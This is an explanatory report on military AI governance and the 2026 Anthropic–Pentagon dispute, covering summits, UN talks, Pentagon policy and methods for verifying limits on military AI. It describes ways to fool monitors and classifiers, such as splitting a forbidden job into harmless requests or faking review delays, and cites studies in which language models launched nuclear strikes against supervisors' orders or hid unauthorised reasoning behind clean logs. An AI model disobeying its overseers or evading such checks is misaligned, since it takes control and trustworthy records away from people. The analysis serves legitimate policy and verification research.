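A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, has produced three documents. More than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. About 60 supported a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a list of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China signed.

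China may have left because the wording became more specific. The American absence probably has more to do with the change of government in Washington, since the Trump administration has resisted international rules on AI generally. Even in the 2026 text, the request that states share information about their oversight applies only where national security permits, and each state decides when that is.

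### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The only negotiation that might produce binding rules takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which attack without anyone approving the strike, for more than a decade. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

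Seven countries, led in the public debate by Brazil, asked the conference to begin negotiating a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries support binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

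The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and recalled that 163 states had asked for negotiations a month earlier. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also reports that procedural quarrels kept the conference from reviewing how members were carrying out the existing convention. This failure is smaller but matters more for verification, since the convention has no inspectors and its members report on their own compliance.

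Any ban will depend on what counts as an autonomous weapon. In a 2018 paper for these talks, China listed five features that a weapon must have to qualify. It must carry a lethal payload, act without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, attack regardless of circumstances or target, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The US definition is far wider and covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

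The fifty drones in the earlier example would be autonomous weapons under the American definition but not under the Chinese one, because the commander can recall them and they attack only tanks. Hardly any general would want a weapon with all five Chinese features, so China could sincerely support a ban on such weapons without giving anything up. In 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. The United States, with its wider definition, has resisted a binding ban. Votes are therefore a poor guide to which army has limited itself more, though counting them would make China look more restrained.

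### Directive 3000.09

The most detailed rule that either country has published is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to make sure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use. The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and the judgment may consist of deciding when, where and why to launch the weapon. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each shot, although many people believe it does.

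The directive's procedural requirements have more force. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions. If the software later changes how the weapon operates, for example through machine learning, testers must examine it again. For weapons that need senior review, the Pentagon's policy chief, research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve development. The policy chief, the vice chairman and the acquisition chief must then approve its use in the field. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

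The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore seems to exclude software that only proposes targets for an officer to accept, although such software may do more than any drone to determine whom an army attacks.

Some outsiders can see much more of the procedure than others. Anyone can read the directive. The Pentagon must also tell the defence committees in Congress about any waiver, and about changes to the directive within 30 days. Until 2029, it must send them a yearly report on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. But the Pentagon writes these notices and reports itself. Chinese officials can read the directive but receive none of the reports, and the Chinese army has no known published equivalent of the directive. AI suppliers get only the information their contracts entitle them to.

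In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The aim was to adopt AI in ways that respect the chain of command. That requires obedience to commanders, but it doesn't specify how much the commanders themselves will decide.

The same month, Bloomberg journalists obtained a revised manual on how US forces choose targets, which the Pentagon had approved in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries their report, quotes a passage on future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current systems, according to the manual, a human initiates the action. The manual also suggests that the speed of war may require complete autonomy. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for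 critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

Both accounts may be accurate, since the manual describes the future and the Pentagon was describing the present. An officer who monitors a machine and could stop it is also "involved" in what it does, so the United States could adopt the new kind of system without breaking Bessent's version of the Shenzhen pledge. The manual is not classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018, and voters learned of the change because somebody showed the manual to a reporter.

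The US military is planning for more autonomy. On 30 September, days after the White House announced its dialogue with China, the US Secretary of War ordered officials to prepare a path to an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* also reports that the Army wants to speed up several autonomous systems for the 2028 fiscal year, including weapons that fire on targets.

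### Are unverified pledges worth having?

War on the Rocks argues that critics are wrong to judge the September agreements as arms control, because the agreements contain no limits or verification. The agreements are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid a war neither wants. The Cold War offers evidence that such steps can work.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the US aircraft taking off nearby were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war. The hotline agreement did not limit either side's forces, so there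 was nothing to verify. The Soviets could easily check Johnson's message against what the aircraft then did.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulated the behaviour of American and Soviet warships, which had been shadowing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships, and their officers met every year to go through complaints. The agreement needed no inspectors because the victim of a breach was always there to see it. Some confrontations still occurred. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. But both sides knew at once what had happened, and the annual meetings continued.

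Supporters also say that a pledge creates an expectation, so departing from it may serve as a warning. A pledge is also easy to make, and officials who meet to discuss it learn whom to call in a crisis. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A leader's promise might at least lead staff officers to write such limits down.

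The opposing view is that a pledge nobody can verify restrains only the side that intends to keep it. American officers are subject to laws, committees and a press that may expose a breach, as the leaked targeting manual suggests, while Chinese officers face much less of this scrutiny. If both governments promised to slow their targeting to allow for human judgement, the United States might comply while China secretly did not. The Soviet Union set a precedent when it signed the ban on biological weapons and then built Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme.

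The Shenzhen pledge should not change anyone's estimate of what either army will do, because an honest government and a cheating one would make the same promise. The pledge could also mislead politicians into treating the question as settled and no longer funding intelligence that might answer it.

Confidence-building measures have also failed in practice when one side refused to take part. In 2023, the year after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary.

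Both sides of this argument claim a little too much. The biological weapons case is good evidence that an unverified treaty can mislead, but weaker evidence that such a treaty constrains the honest party, because the United States had decided to give up its weapons for its own reasons in 1969, three years before the treaty. The hotline and the naval agreement are much better evidence for the September incident channel than for the Shenzhen pledge. A message about an accident can be useful even between governments that distrust each other, and a captain can see a gun pointing at his ship, but nobody could as easily notice a breach of the Shenzhen pledge.

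This matters more when a government has more to gain by cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal that nobody is tempted to break needs no monitoring. The Lima statement is close to that case, because few leaders would want a machine to decide on nuclear war for them. The temptation is much greater in ordinary targeting, where the side that acts faster may win. Liao says the Chinese army wants AI so it can act faster than its adversaries, and according to the revised American manual, AI is expected to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. The Shenzhen pledge, the one with no text, therefore covers the decisions that most need checking.

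Governments could instead make promises about behaviour the other side can see. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 that states adapt the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to autonomous ships and aircraft. If a rule required armed drones to stay a set distance from the other side's warships, a warship's crew would know whether a drone had complied, though not whether a human had approved its actions.

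## Which technical and human methods could check limits on military AI?

Suppose a government pledges that no system will attack a target without a person's approval. Its army trains an image-recognition model on several thousand chips in a data centre. Officers at headquarters use a planning program that runs on a few servers and proposes targets, and armed drones carry out the strikes. The pledge covers the targeting decisions and the strikes, but much of the research on verification has been about checking activity in data centres.

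Baker and colleagues group the most promising of these methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could check both the chip uses a host declares and any it hides. Both checks matter because a cheating host needs to evade only one and will choose the weaker. Using several layers helps because a trick that fools a power meter will not stop an engineer from reporting the cheating.

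| Layer | Who measures what | What else it could expose | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The host's own chips sign records of what they run | Models and data, if the protection fails | Early versions on sale, probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy data passing between chips | The same | Designs, with the strongest needing new hardware |
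| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, heat or emissions | When and how hard a cluster works | Analysis methods incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to the inspectors | Other secrets the staff know | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | The same | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Foreign agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | Anything the agencies find | Already in use |

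### Chips that sign for their own work

An attestation is a signed, tamper-evident record of what a computer ran. To produce one, a chip needs a private key, a secret number stored where even the chip's owner cannot read it. When the chip starts, a feature called *secure boot* allows it to load only approved system software. That software records which program, model and data the chip is using and signs the record with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. Baker and colleagues also outline a way to stop an owner from deleting records or failing to make them.

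A more drastic version would lock the chip unless its records showed that it was being used within the rules. This would also deal with hidden clusters, because their chips would stop working. But whoever controlled the lock could use it for sabotage, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

The whole scheme depends on keeping the key secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign false records. Security features of this kind have a poor history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification, and Intel counted 55 flaws discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's products. An army trying to cheat would have more money than the student and would keep the chips in its own building. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing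 four million leading chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

If the security held, attestation could provide some evidence about the approval pledge. The planning servers' records could show that the declared program ran at 14:02, proposed a lorry as a target and waited for an "approved" signal before passing the target on. That would rule out a version of the program that skipped the approval step. But the chip would receive the same signal if the officer had tapped the screen without looking, or had set up a script to approve targets for him.

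### Devices attached to the chips

Inspectors could instead attach separate devices to the host's chips. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, which inspectors can compare with what the declared work should have produced. To cover all the traffic, a tap has to sit on connections that are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign those connections. Taps placed further from the chip are easier to install but miss more of the traffic. The host would also have to share the keys to any encrypted traffic.

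Physical sensors record power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Analysts can use the power readings to estimate how many calculations the chips performed, then subtract the number that the declared work required. A large remainder suggests undeclared work. The estimate is rough because some programs use electricity more efficiently than others. Precise accounting might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

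A tap or sensor could also be a spying device. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design, and that the host be allowed to scan the devices and take apart a random sample.

Inspectors cannot tell from power readings whether the host did the work it declared, but they could rerun randomly chosen pieces of that work on computers they trust and compare the results. A host that did the declared work can still fail this test, because computers round off numbers, and chips that add the same numbers in a different order may reach slightly different totals. When the work is running a finished model, the host can largely avoid this problem by using whole-number arithmetic.

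If the host has falsified a share *f* of the pieces and inspectors rerun *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one false piece is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If inspectors can recognise a false piece when they rerun it, rerunning 45 randomly chosen pieces gives them a 90% chance of catching a host that has falsified 5% of the pieces. If the host has falsified only 0.1%, they need to rerun about 2,300 for the same chance. A forbidden training run would resemble the 5% case, because it would occupy a large part of a cluster for months. Producing one evening's target list would take far less than 0.1% of the cluster's work.

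Baker and colleagues think that chip security and network taps might eventually cover small uses too. A developer could encrypt a model so that only monitored chips could decrypt it, and inspectors would know every time it ran. In the example, inspectors could list each time headquarters asked the planning model for targets. They could not tell what the officers did with the answers, or whether the army had trained a second model without a large cluster.

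Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour a cruder method of separating training from use. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are only text. The host could therefore divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. This should need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The method suits a treaty against large training runs, but it would not help verify the approval pledge, because a group of 128 chips could still produce targets.

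### People who might talk

The remaining three layers rely on the difficulty of keeping many people quiet. In the whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues describe, the host regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. All visits last equally long, so their length does not reveal who is a whistleblower. Inside, an employee can read the host's declarations on a computer that representatives of both sides supervise without seeing the screen. She can then report anything that contradicts what she knows from her work. The two sides agree beforehand which subjects she may discuss. Rewards or asylum abroad might encourage reports, but inspectors should pay only for claims they can confirm.

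The formula for rerunning work also shows how the chance of a report grows with the number of people who know about a violation. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting it (an invented figure) and decides independently. The chance of at least one report is 95% if 300 people know, but only 11% if twelve do. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that size would risk exposure. A state could reduce the risk by dividing up the work and choosing loyal staff, and AI itself may reduce the number of engineers the state needs.

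An army might need only a commander and a few programmers to remove the approval step from its drones, but the officers who used to give approval would notice. Those officers would be under orders, and soldiers who discuss operations with foreign inspectors risk prosecution as spies. Members of a unit are unlikely to decide independently whether to talk, so the real chance of a report could be well below what the formula gives.

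Interviews can expose a violation even when nobody means to reveal it. Inspectors could ask officers separately how long they study each target and how often they reject one. If the officers said they rejected about a third of the proposals but the planning program's records showed no rejections, the discrepancy would need an explanation. However, officers can agree on a story beforehand, and Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

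Intelligence agencies can collect evidence without the host country's permission. An intercepted order to stop waiting for human approval would be very strong evidence of a breach, but the agency might refuse to publish it for fear of exposing its source. Other governments would then have to take the accusation on trust, as they did for much of the American case against Russia's 9M729 missile.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The more cautious view seems right for armies, which are used to keeping secrets. Even so, people are the best source of evidence about the approval pledge, because officers know whether they really considered a target before approving it.

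### Using access instead of technology

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how soon various methods could be ready. Inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres to count AI chips, and countries could set up a register of the chips' owners and locations in less than a year. A separate security processor, sealed beside each existing chip in a tamper-proof case, would take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and fit. New chips with stronger built-in security would take at least two years, and then more than another year to make up most of the world's supply. These periods begin when work starts, and most of the methods in the survey still needed years of research.

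Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. If inspectors cannot yet verify a chip's location through the chip itself, they can count the chips in a building and leave cameras to check that nobody moves them. This needs no new inventions, but governments have to agree to let the inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement, and their study does not cover autonomous weapons.

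Inspectors could check the approval pledge by watching the room where officers approve targets, either in person or by camera, much as a camera could monitor a data centre. This would give better evidence than any attestation, because the inspectors could see officers study the pictures and sometimes reject a target. It would also show a rival which targets the army had found, how quickly it could act and what its sensors had missed. It would therefore easily meet Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement but badly fail their security requirement. Governments are very unlikely to let foreigners watch them plan a battle, even if they might let them count their chips.

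### The same drone with and without an officer

Two drones may have the same airframe, camera, processor and radio even if only one waits for an operator's approval. The difference could be a few lines of code or a single setting. Their radio signals may not distinguish them either, because a drone that chooses its own targets can still send video to its operator. Planning software is even harder to judge because observers outside headquarters can't see it.

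A 2021 CSET report by Matthew Mittelsteadt proposes a way to inspect the drone itself. No army is likely to let inspectors read all of a weapon's software, which many experts had assumed was necessary because an AI program could be hidden in any part left unread. Some of the software would be unintelligible anyway, because even engineers cannot fully explain the programs that machine learning produces.

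A drone consists of many subsystems, such as navigation, communications, fuel and weapons, which often have their own software. Under Mittelsteadt's proposal, the host could keep most of these, including the operating system, closed to inspectors as *quarantine zones*. Inspectors would assume that any quarantine zone might contain AI. The subsystem that releases the weapon would be a *verification zone*, open to inspection.

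Inspectors would then trace where the release subsystem gets its commands. If a command to fire could come from a quarantine zone, they could not rule out that an AI program had sent it. If it could come only from inspected parts that contained no AI and led back to a person, the drone would pass. A small program called a checkpoint could control what crosses between zones. It might let a navigation AI send the weapon a target's coordinates but not a command to fire. Designers could also leave out the wire between the two subsystems.

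Of all the technical methods, this one comes closest to checking the pledge itself. It could show that the drone's own targeting software could not fire the weapon on the day of the inspection. It would also reveal how the release system worked, including any weaknesses a hacker could use, so Mittelsteadt expects designers to keep secret technology out of the inspected zones. Most existing weapons are not neatly divided into such zones, so armies would have to build them into new weapons.

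Inspectors would also have to trace the command to fire back beyond the drone. It may arrive by radio from a ground station, so they would need to examine the station and any computers connected to it. If they reached a button on an officer's desk, they would know that the system had a place for human approval, but not whether an officer would be the one pressing the button next month.

A quicker inspection would look only for AI chips near the weapon. This would expose fewer secrets, but it could miss AI running on an ordinary processor, which is slower but may be enough for a small drone. Mittelsteadt recommends this inspection as a first check to decide which weapons need a closer look.

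### After the inspectors leave

The host could change the software as soon as an inspection ended. Mittelsteadt's main remedy is a *hash*, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. He ran the Book of Genesis, almost 40,000 words long, through a standard function and got a string of 64 characters. It is practically impossible to recover the text from the string, so inspectors could keep the hash of a drone's code without keeping the code, then compare it with a new hash on their next visit. A device on the drone could also broadcast the hash from time to time.

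Matching hashes show that the code is the same at both inspections, but not that it stayed the same in between. They also may not cover the settings. If the program has a mode in which it approves its own proposals, a commander could switch that mode on without changing the code. Inspectors would have to find the mode when they first read the code, or include the settings in the hash. Ordinary updates also change the hash, and each one may require another inspection.

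Mittelsteadt's other proposal uses the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronics give off when they run code. A sensor fixed to the drone would learn the radiation patterns of the inspected software and alert inspectors when it detected an unfamiliar pattern. Like the neutron measurements on Soviet missiles, this would let inspectors test an object from the outside without learning its design. In research funded by the US military, a very similar technique detected malicious software more than 99% of the time.

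That research was not about drones or human approval. Wear on the circuits, nearby power lines and radar jamming can change the radiation, so a drone on a battlefield might set off many false alarms. A self-approval mode that was already running when the sensor learned the normal patterns would not set off an alarm.

### A record of every attack

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed keeping tamper-evident records of each engagement, so that inspectors could examine how an army had used a weapon as well as how it was built. The hashing technique Mittelsteadt applies to code would also work for records of attacks. After each strike, the army could save a file containing the picture the operator saw, the operator's identity, and the times at which the program proposed the target and the operator approved it. The army would keep the file secret but send its hash to an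 outside body at once. If another government later questioned the strike, the army could produce the file, and any edits would be detectable because the file would no longer match the hash.

An agreement of this kind would have an advantage over checks on data centres, because people usually know when they have been attacked. If a drone destroys a bridge at 14:10 and the outside body has no hash from around that time, the army has failed to keep a required record, and the body can find this out without searching for a hidden site. This would be harder in a large war, where the victims may not know whether a drone or an artillery shell hit the bridge, or whose it was.

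Timestamps in the files could also help show whether officers reviewed targets carefully. An officer who approved forty targets in two minutes spent an average of three seconds on each, too little for careful review. But an army that expected this check could program a delay and have the software enter an officer's name. The hash would not expose the deception, because it proves only that the file has not changed since it was hashed. If the console produced its own attestations, the file would be harder to fake, but they still would not show who pressed the button.

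These records would expose some military secrets. The number of hashes arriving each day would show how busy the drone force was, and any opened file would show how good its cameras were. An army would probably prefer to open only the files that supported its case, so the agreement would need to let the outside body choose some of the files to open.

An accurate record of a real approval may still omit something important. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators flawless security logs while basing its advice on threat assessments they never authorised. If an officer approved a strike on that advice, the record would accurately show that the officer had kept the pledge, even though the machine had effectively made the decision.

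### What is there to measure?

The rules that Baker and colleagues hope to make verifiable include military limits, such as a restriction on large models made specially for military purposes. Inspectors might enforce this restriction by testing the training data for material about weapons, though they might be able to confirm the contents of 90% of the data but not all of it. Baker and colleagues also warn that small models may be good enough for narrow military jobs.

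In the example, inspectors might one day be able to confirm that the army had trained no model above an agreed size, or that it had not trained a large model mainly on battlefield images. Both limits would be useful, but the army could respect them and still let its drones attack without approval, using a small model or one it had trained before the agreement.

Fujimoto and Benz argue that inspectors have no equivalent for AI of the repeatable physical measurements used in nuclear arms control, and that no measurement shows whether an AI system will do something catastrophic. They cite simulations in which five language models, acting as national leaders, all tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In a later study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. Fujimoto and Benz argue that two governments relying on models like these could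 not enforce an arms control agreement, because neither could detect in advance that a model would disobey.

They also offer a partial answer based on computing power, which can be measured. They suspect that it is more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally. If experiments confirmed this, governments could limit and monitor the computing power behind military AI. The hypothesis looks weakest for weapons, because a model that identifies a lorry may be small enough to run on a drone.

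A more promising reply is that inspectors don't need to predict what an AI system will do if the rule is about something they can measure. Experts from both sides can calculate the same hash or confirm that a wire is missing, and these results are as objective as a neutron count. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) find in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that limits on weapons work best when they are simple and clear, like the bans on gas and blinding lasers, and when armies can obey them in practice. The government in the example could therefore replace its pledge with a narrower one, that the weapon on every drone will accept firing commands only from a ground station that inspectors have examined. Inspectors could check this on a sample of drones.

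The narrower pledge would not cover how carefully an officer considers a target or how much the planning program influences him. It could also be hard to keep in wartime, because an enemy who jammed the radio link would disarm every drone that complied with it. Scharre and Lamberth describe how governments tried to limit the use of submarines in the early twentieth century, then abandoned their restraint once war showed how hard the limits were to follow. An army whose drones had stopped working would have a strong reason to reconnect the wire, and would be unlikely to admit inspectors at that point.

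## Can an AI company tell whether a military customer keeps to its limits?

Whether an AI company can tell if a military customer keeps to its limits depends largely on where the model runs and who can read the records it leaves. The company should find checking easier than a foreign inspector would, because it built the model, has a contract with the military, and may have engineers working alongside the officers who use it. Still, in 2026 Anthropic told an American court that it could not see what the Pentagon was doing with its model, Claude. The same year, its rival OpenAI announced that it would be able to verify the Pentagon's compliance with similar limits.

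### Two limits and no view of the customer

According to Scientific American, Anthropic made Claude available in late 2024 on a platform run by the data-analysis company Palantir, for work classified up to "secret". From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Throughout this period, the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

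In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not read the prompts users sent to the model. Claude Gov included a monitoring program that gave prompts a risk score, but the program could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores, which might have pointed to a breach.

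In January 2026 US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. News reports the next month claimed that they had used Claude. According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a military software supplier. The court order doesn't name the operation, though press accounts linked a question of this kind to Venezuela. It is also unclear whether the executive was concerned about Claude's ability to do the job, the job's legality, or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. The Pentagon still listed the executive's question to the supplier among its reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk.

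The war with Iran, which began at the end of February, made the problem more serious. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets through Palantir's Maven Smart System. During the war, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International called it an unlawful American strike and counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike, but that such a use would not have violated either of the company's limits.

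The second part of his answer depends on an assumption about the first. The strike would have been autonomous warfare if software alone had chosen the target, but not if an officer approved it, whatever else was wrong with the strike. Anthropic could classify a use that somebody described to it, but it could not find out which use had taken place.

### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into all its contracts for AI services within 180 days. Under this wording, the military may use a system for any lawful purpose, and the supplier may not add its own limits. Hegseth also told officials to choose models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks this instruction covers technical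 filters as well as contract terms.

"Any lawful use" also changes what a supplier would have to check. Someone who read enough requests might recognise mass surveillance. But whether a particular piece of surveillance is lawful depends on court orders, presidential directives and legal opinions. Some of these are secret, so a company could read every request and still not know whether the surveillance was lawful. Meanwhile, the government acts on its own reading of the law.

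Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new wording. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

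### The supplier as a risk

The Pentagon argues that a commander in the middle of an operation can't stop to negotiate with a software company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, denies that the company ever asked for a role in approving operations. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that a government lawyer raised a broader fear at a hearing, that Anthropic might dislike what the military was doing and "manipulate the software" so that it stopped working as expected. Hegseth added a democratic objection, that the president and the voters should direct the armed forces, not unelected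 technology executives.

Part of the Pentagon's case was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic replied that a deployed copy never changes by itself, that the company could not access it, and that any replacement would first have to pass the government's tests. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account of the litigation, the government abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

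The worry about training is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic fixed the problem, but a general could reasonably fear a refusal that testing had missed. However, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

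To show in court that it could not interfere with military operations, Anthropic had to show that it could not see them. This was its best defence, but also the best evidence that nobody at the company could check whether the military kept to its limits. A supplier that read the military's prompts would have been much better placed to notice a breach, but it might also have learned about targets before an attack. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between rival states, but it also arises between a supplier and a customer on the same side.

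Anthropic challenged two designations, each made under a different law, and has won one case and lost the other. In August Judge Lin struck down the first designation. She held that the law it relied on was about sabotage by an adversary, and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers any person who may "manipulate" a product. The majority ruled that a company does this when it trains a model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that intentions did not matter. The dissenting judge, Karen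 Henderson, thought the law should reach only deceptive or subversive acts.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". In the same interview, he described Anthropic's terms as barring battlefield management and weapons development, which is much wider than the two limits Anthropic says it insisted on (interview reproduced in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

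### OpenAI's claim to verify

OpenAI's three red lines for its military work prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claims that its way of deploying models will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It relies on a safety stack that it controls, models that run only in the cloud, and employees with security clearances.

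However, the red lines differ from the contract. The published contract wording allows use for "all lawful purposes". It prohibits the military from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each shot. An autonomous strike could therefore cross OpenAI's red line and still comply with the contract. Even if OpenAI detected it, the company would have no contractual right to stop it.

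OpenAI also claims that the contract locks in the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes cannot loosen the limits. The published extract gives a date for Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date. The missing date could matter soon, because the White House ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive.

#### What a classifier can see

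A classifier is an AI program that reads each request, and perhaps the model's answer, and estimates how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. It can keep a record, alert a person or block the answer. Classifiers work best when a forbidden request looks different from a permitted one. A question about how to make nerve gas, for example, is fairly easy to recognize from its wording.

Military requests seldom reveal so much. Suppose the model receives twelve drone photographs and a question about which vehicles probably carry air-defence missiles. The request could come from an analyst writing a report, an instructor preparing an exercise, or a program that passes the answers straight to armed drones. The photographs and the question could be identical in all three cases, so the classifier would give them the same score.

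A user can also divide a forbidden job into harmless pieces. To track an American citizen, an analyst might ask the model to tidy a list of phone records, match it against a list of addresses, and sort the result by date. Each request is ordinary office work. A classifier that examined the whole sequence would be more likely to detect the job than one that examined each request alone, but the analyst could do one of the steps with different software.

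Patterns across many requests can reveal more than their content. If questions arrive every two seconds, day and night, in the same format, a program is probably sending them. The supplier could reasonably ask whether anyone reads the answers before the military acts on them. The pattern doesn't prove that nobody does, because the program might be preparing a report for an officer to read in the morning.

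Rare breaches are also hard to find among many innocent requests. Suppose a military customer sends a million requests a day, of which 100 are breaches, and a classifier catches 90% of the breaches while wrongly flagging 1% of the other requests (all invented figures). The classifier will raise about 10,090 alerts a day, only 90 of them real. At two minutes each, checking them would take 42 people a full working day. The supplier could raise the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more breaches.

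#### What the cloud adds

OpenAI argues that a cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons because they need a model on board, which the industry calls edge deployment. This is persuasive for a drone that has to work without a radio link. But a drone with a working link could receive targets from a model in a data centre. The model could also list targets in the cloud, and different software on the drone could attack them without any officer's approval.

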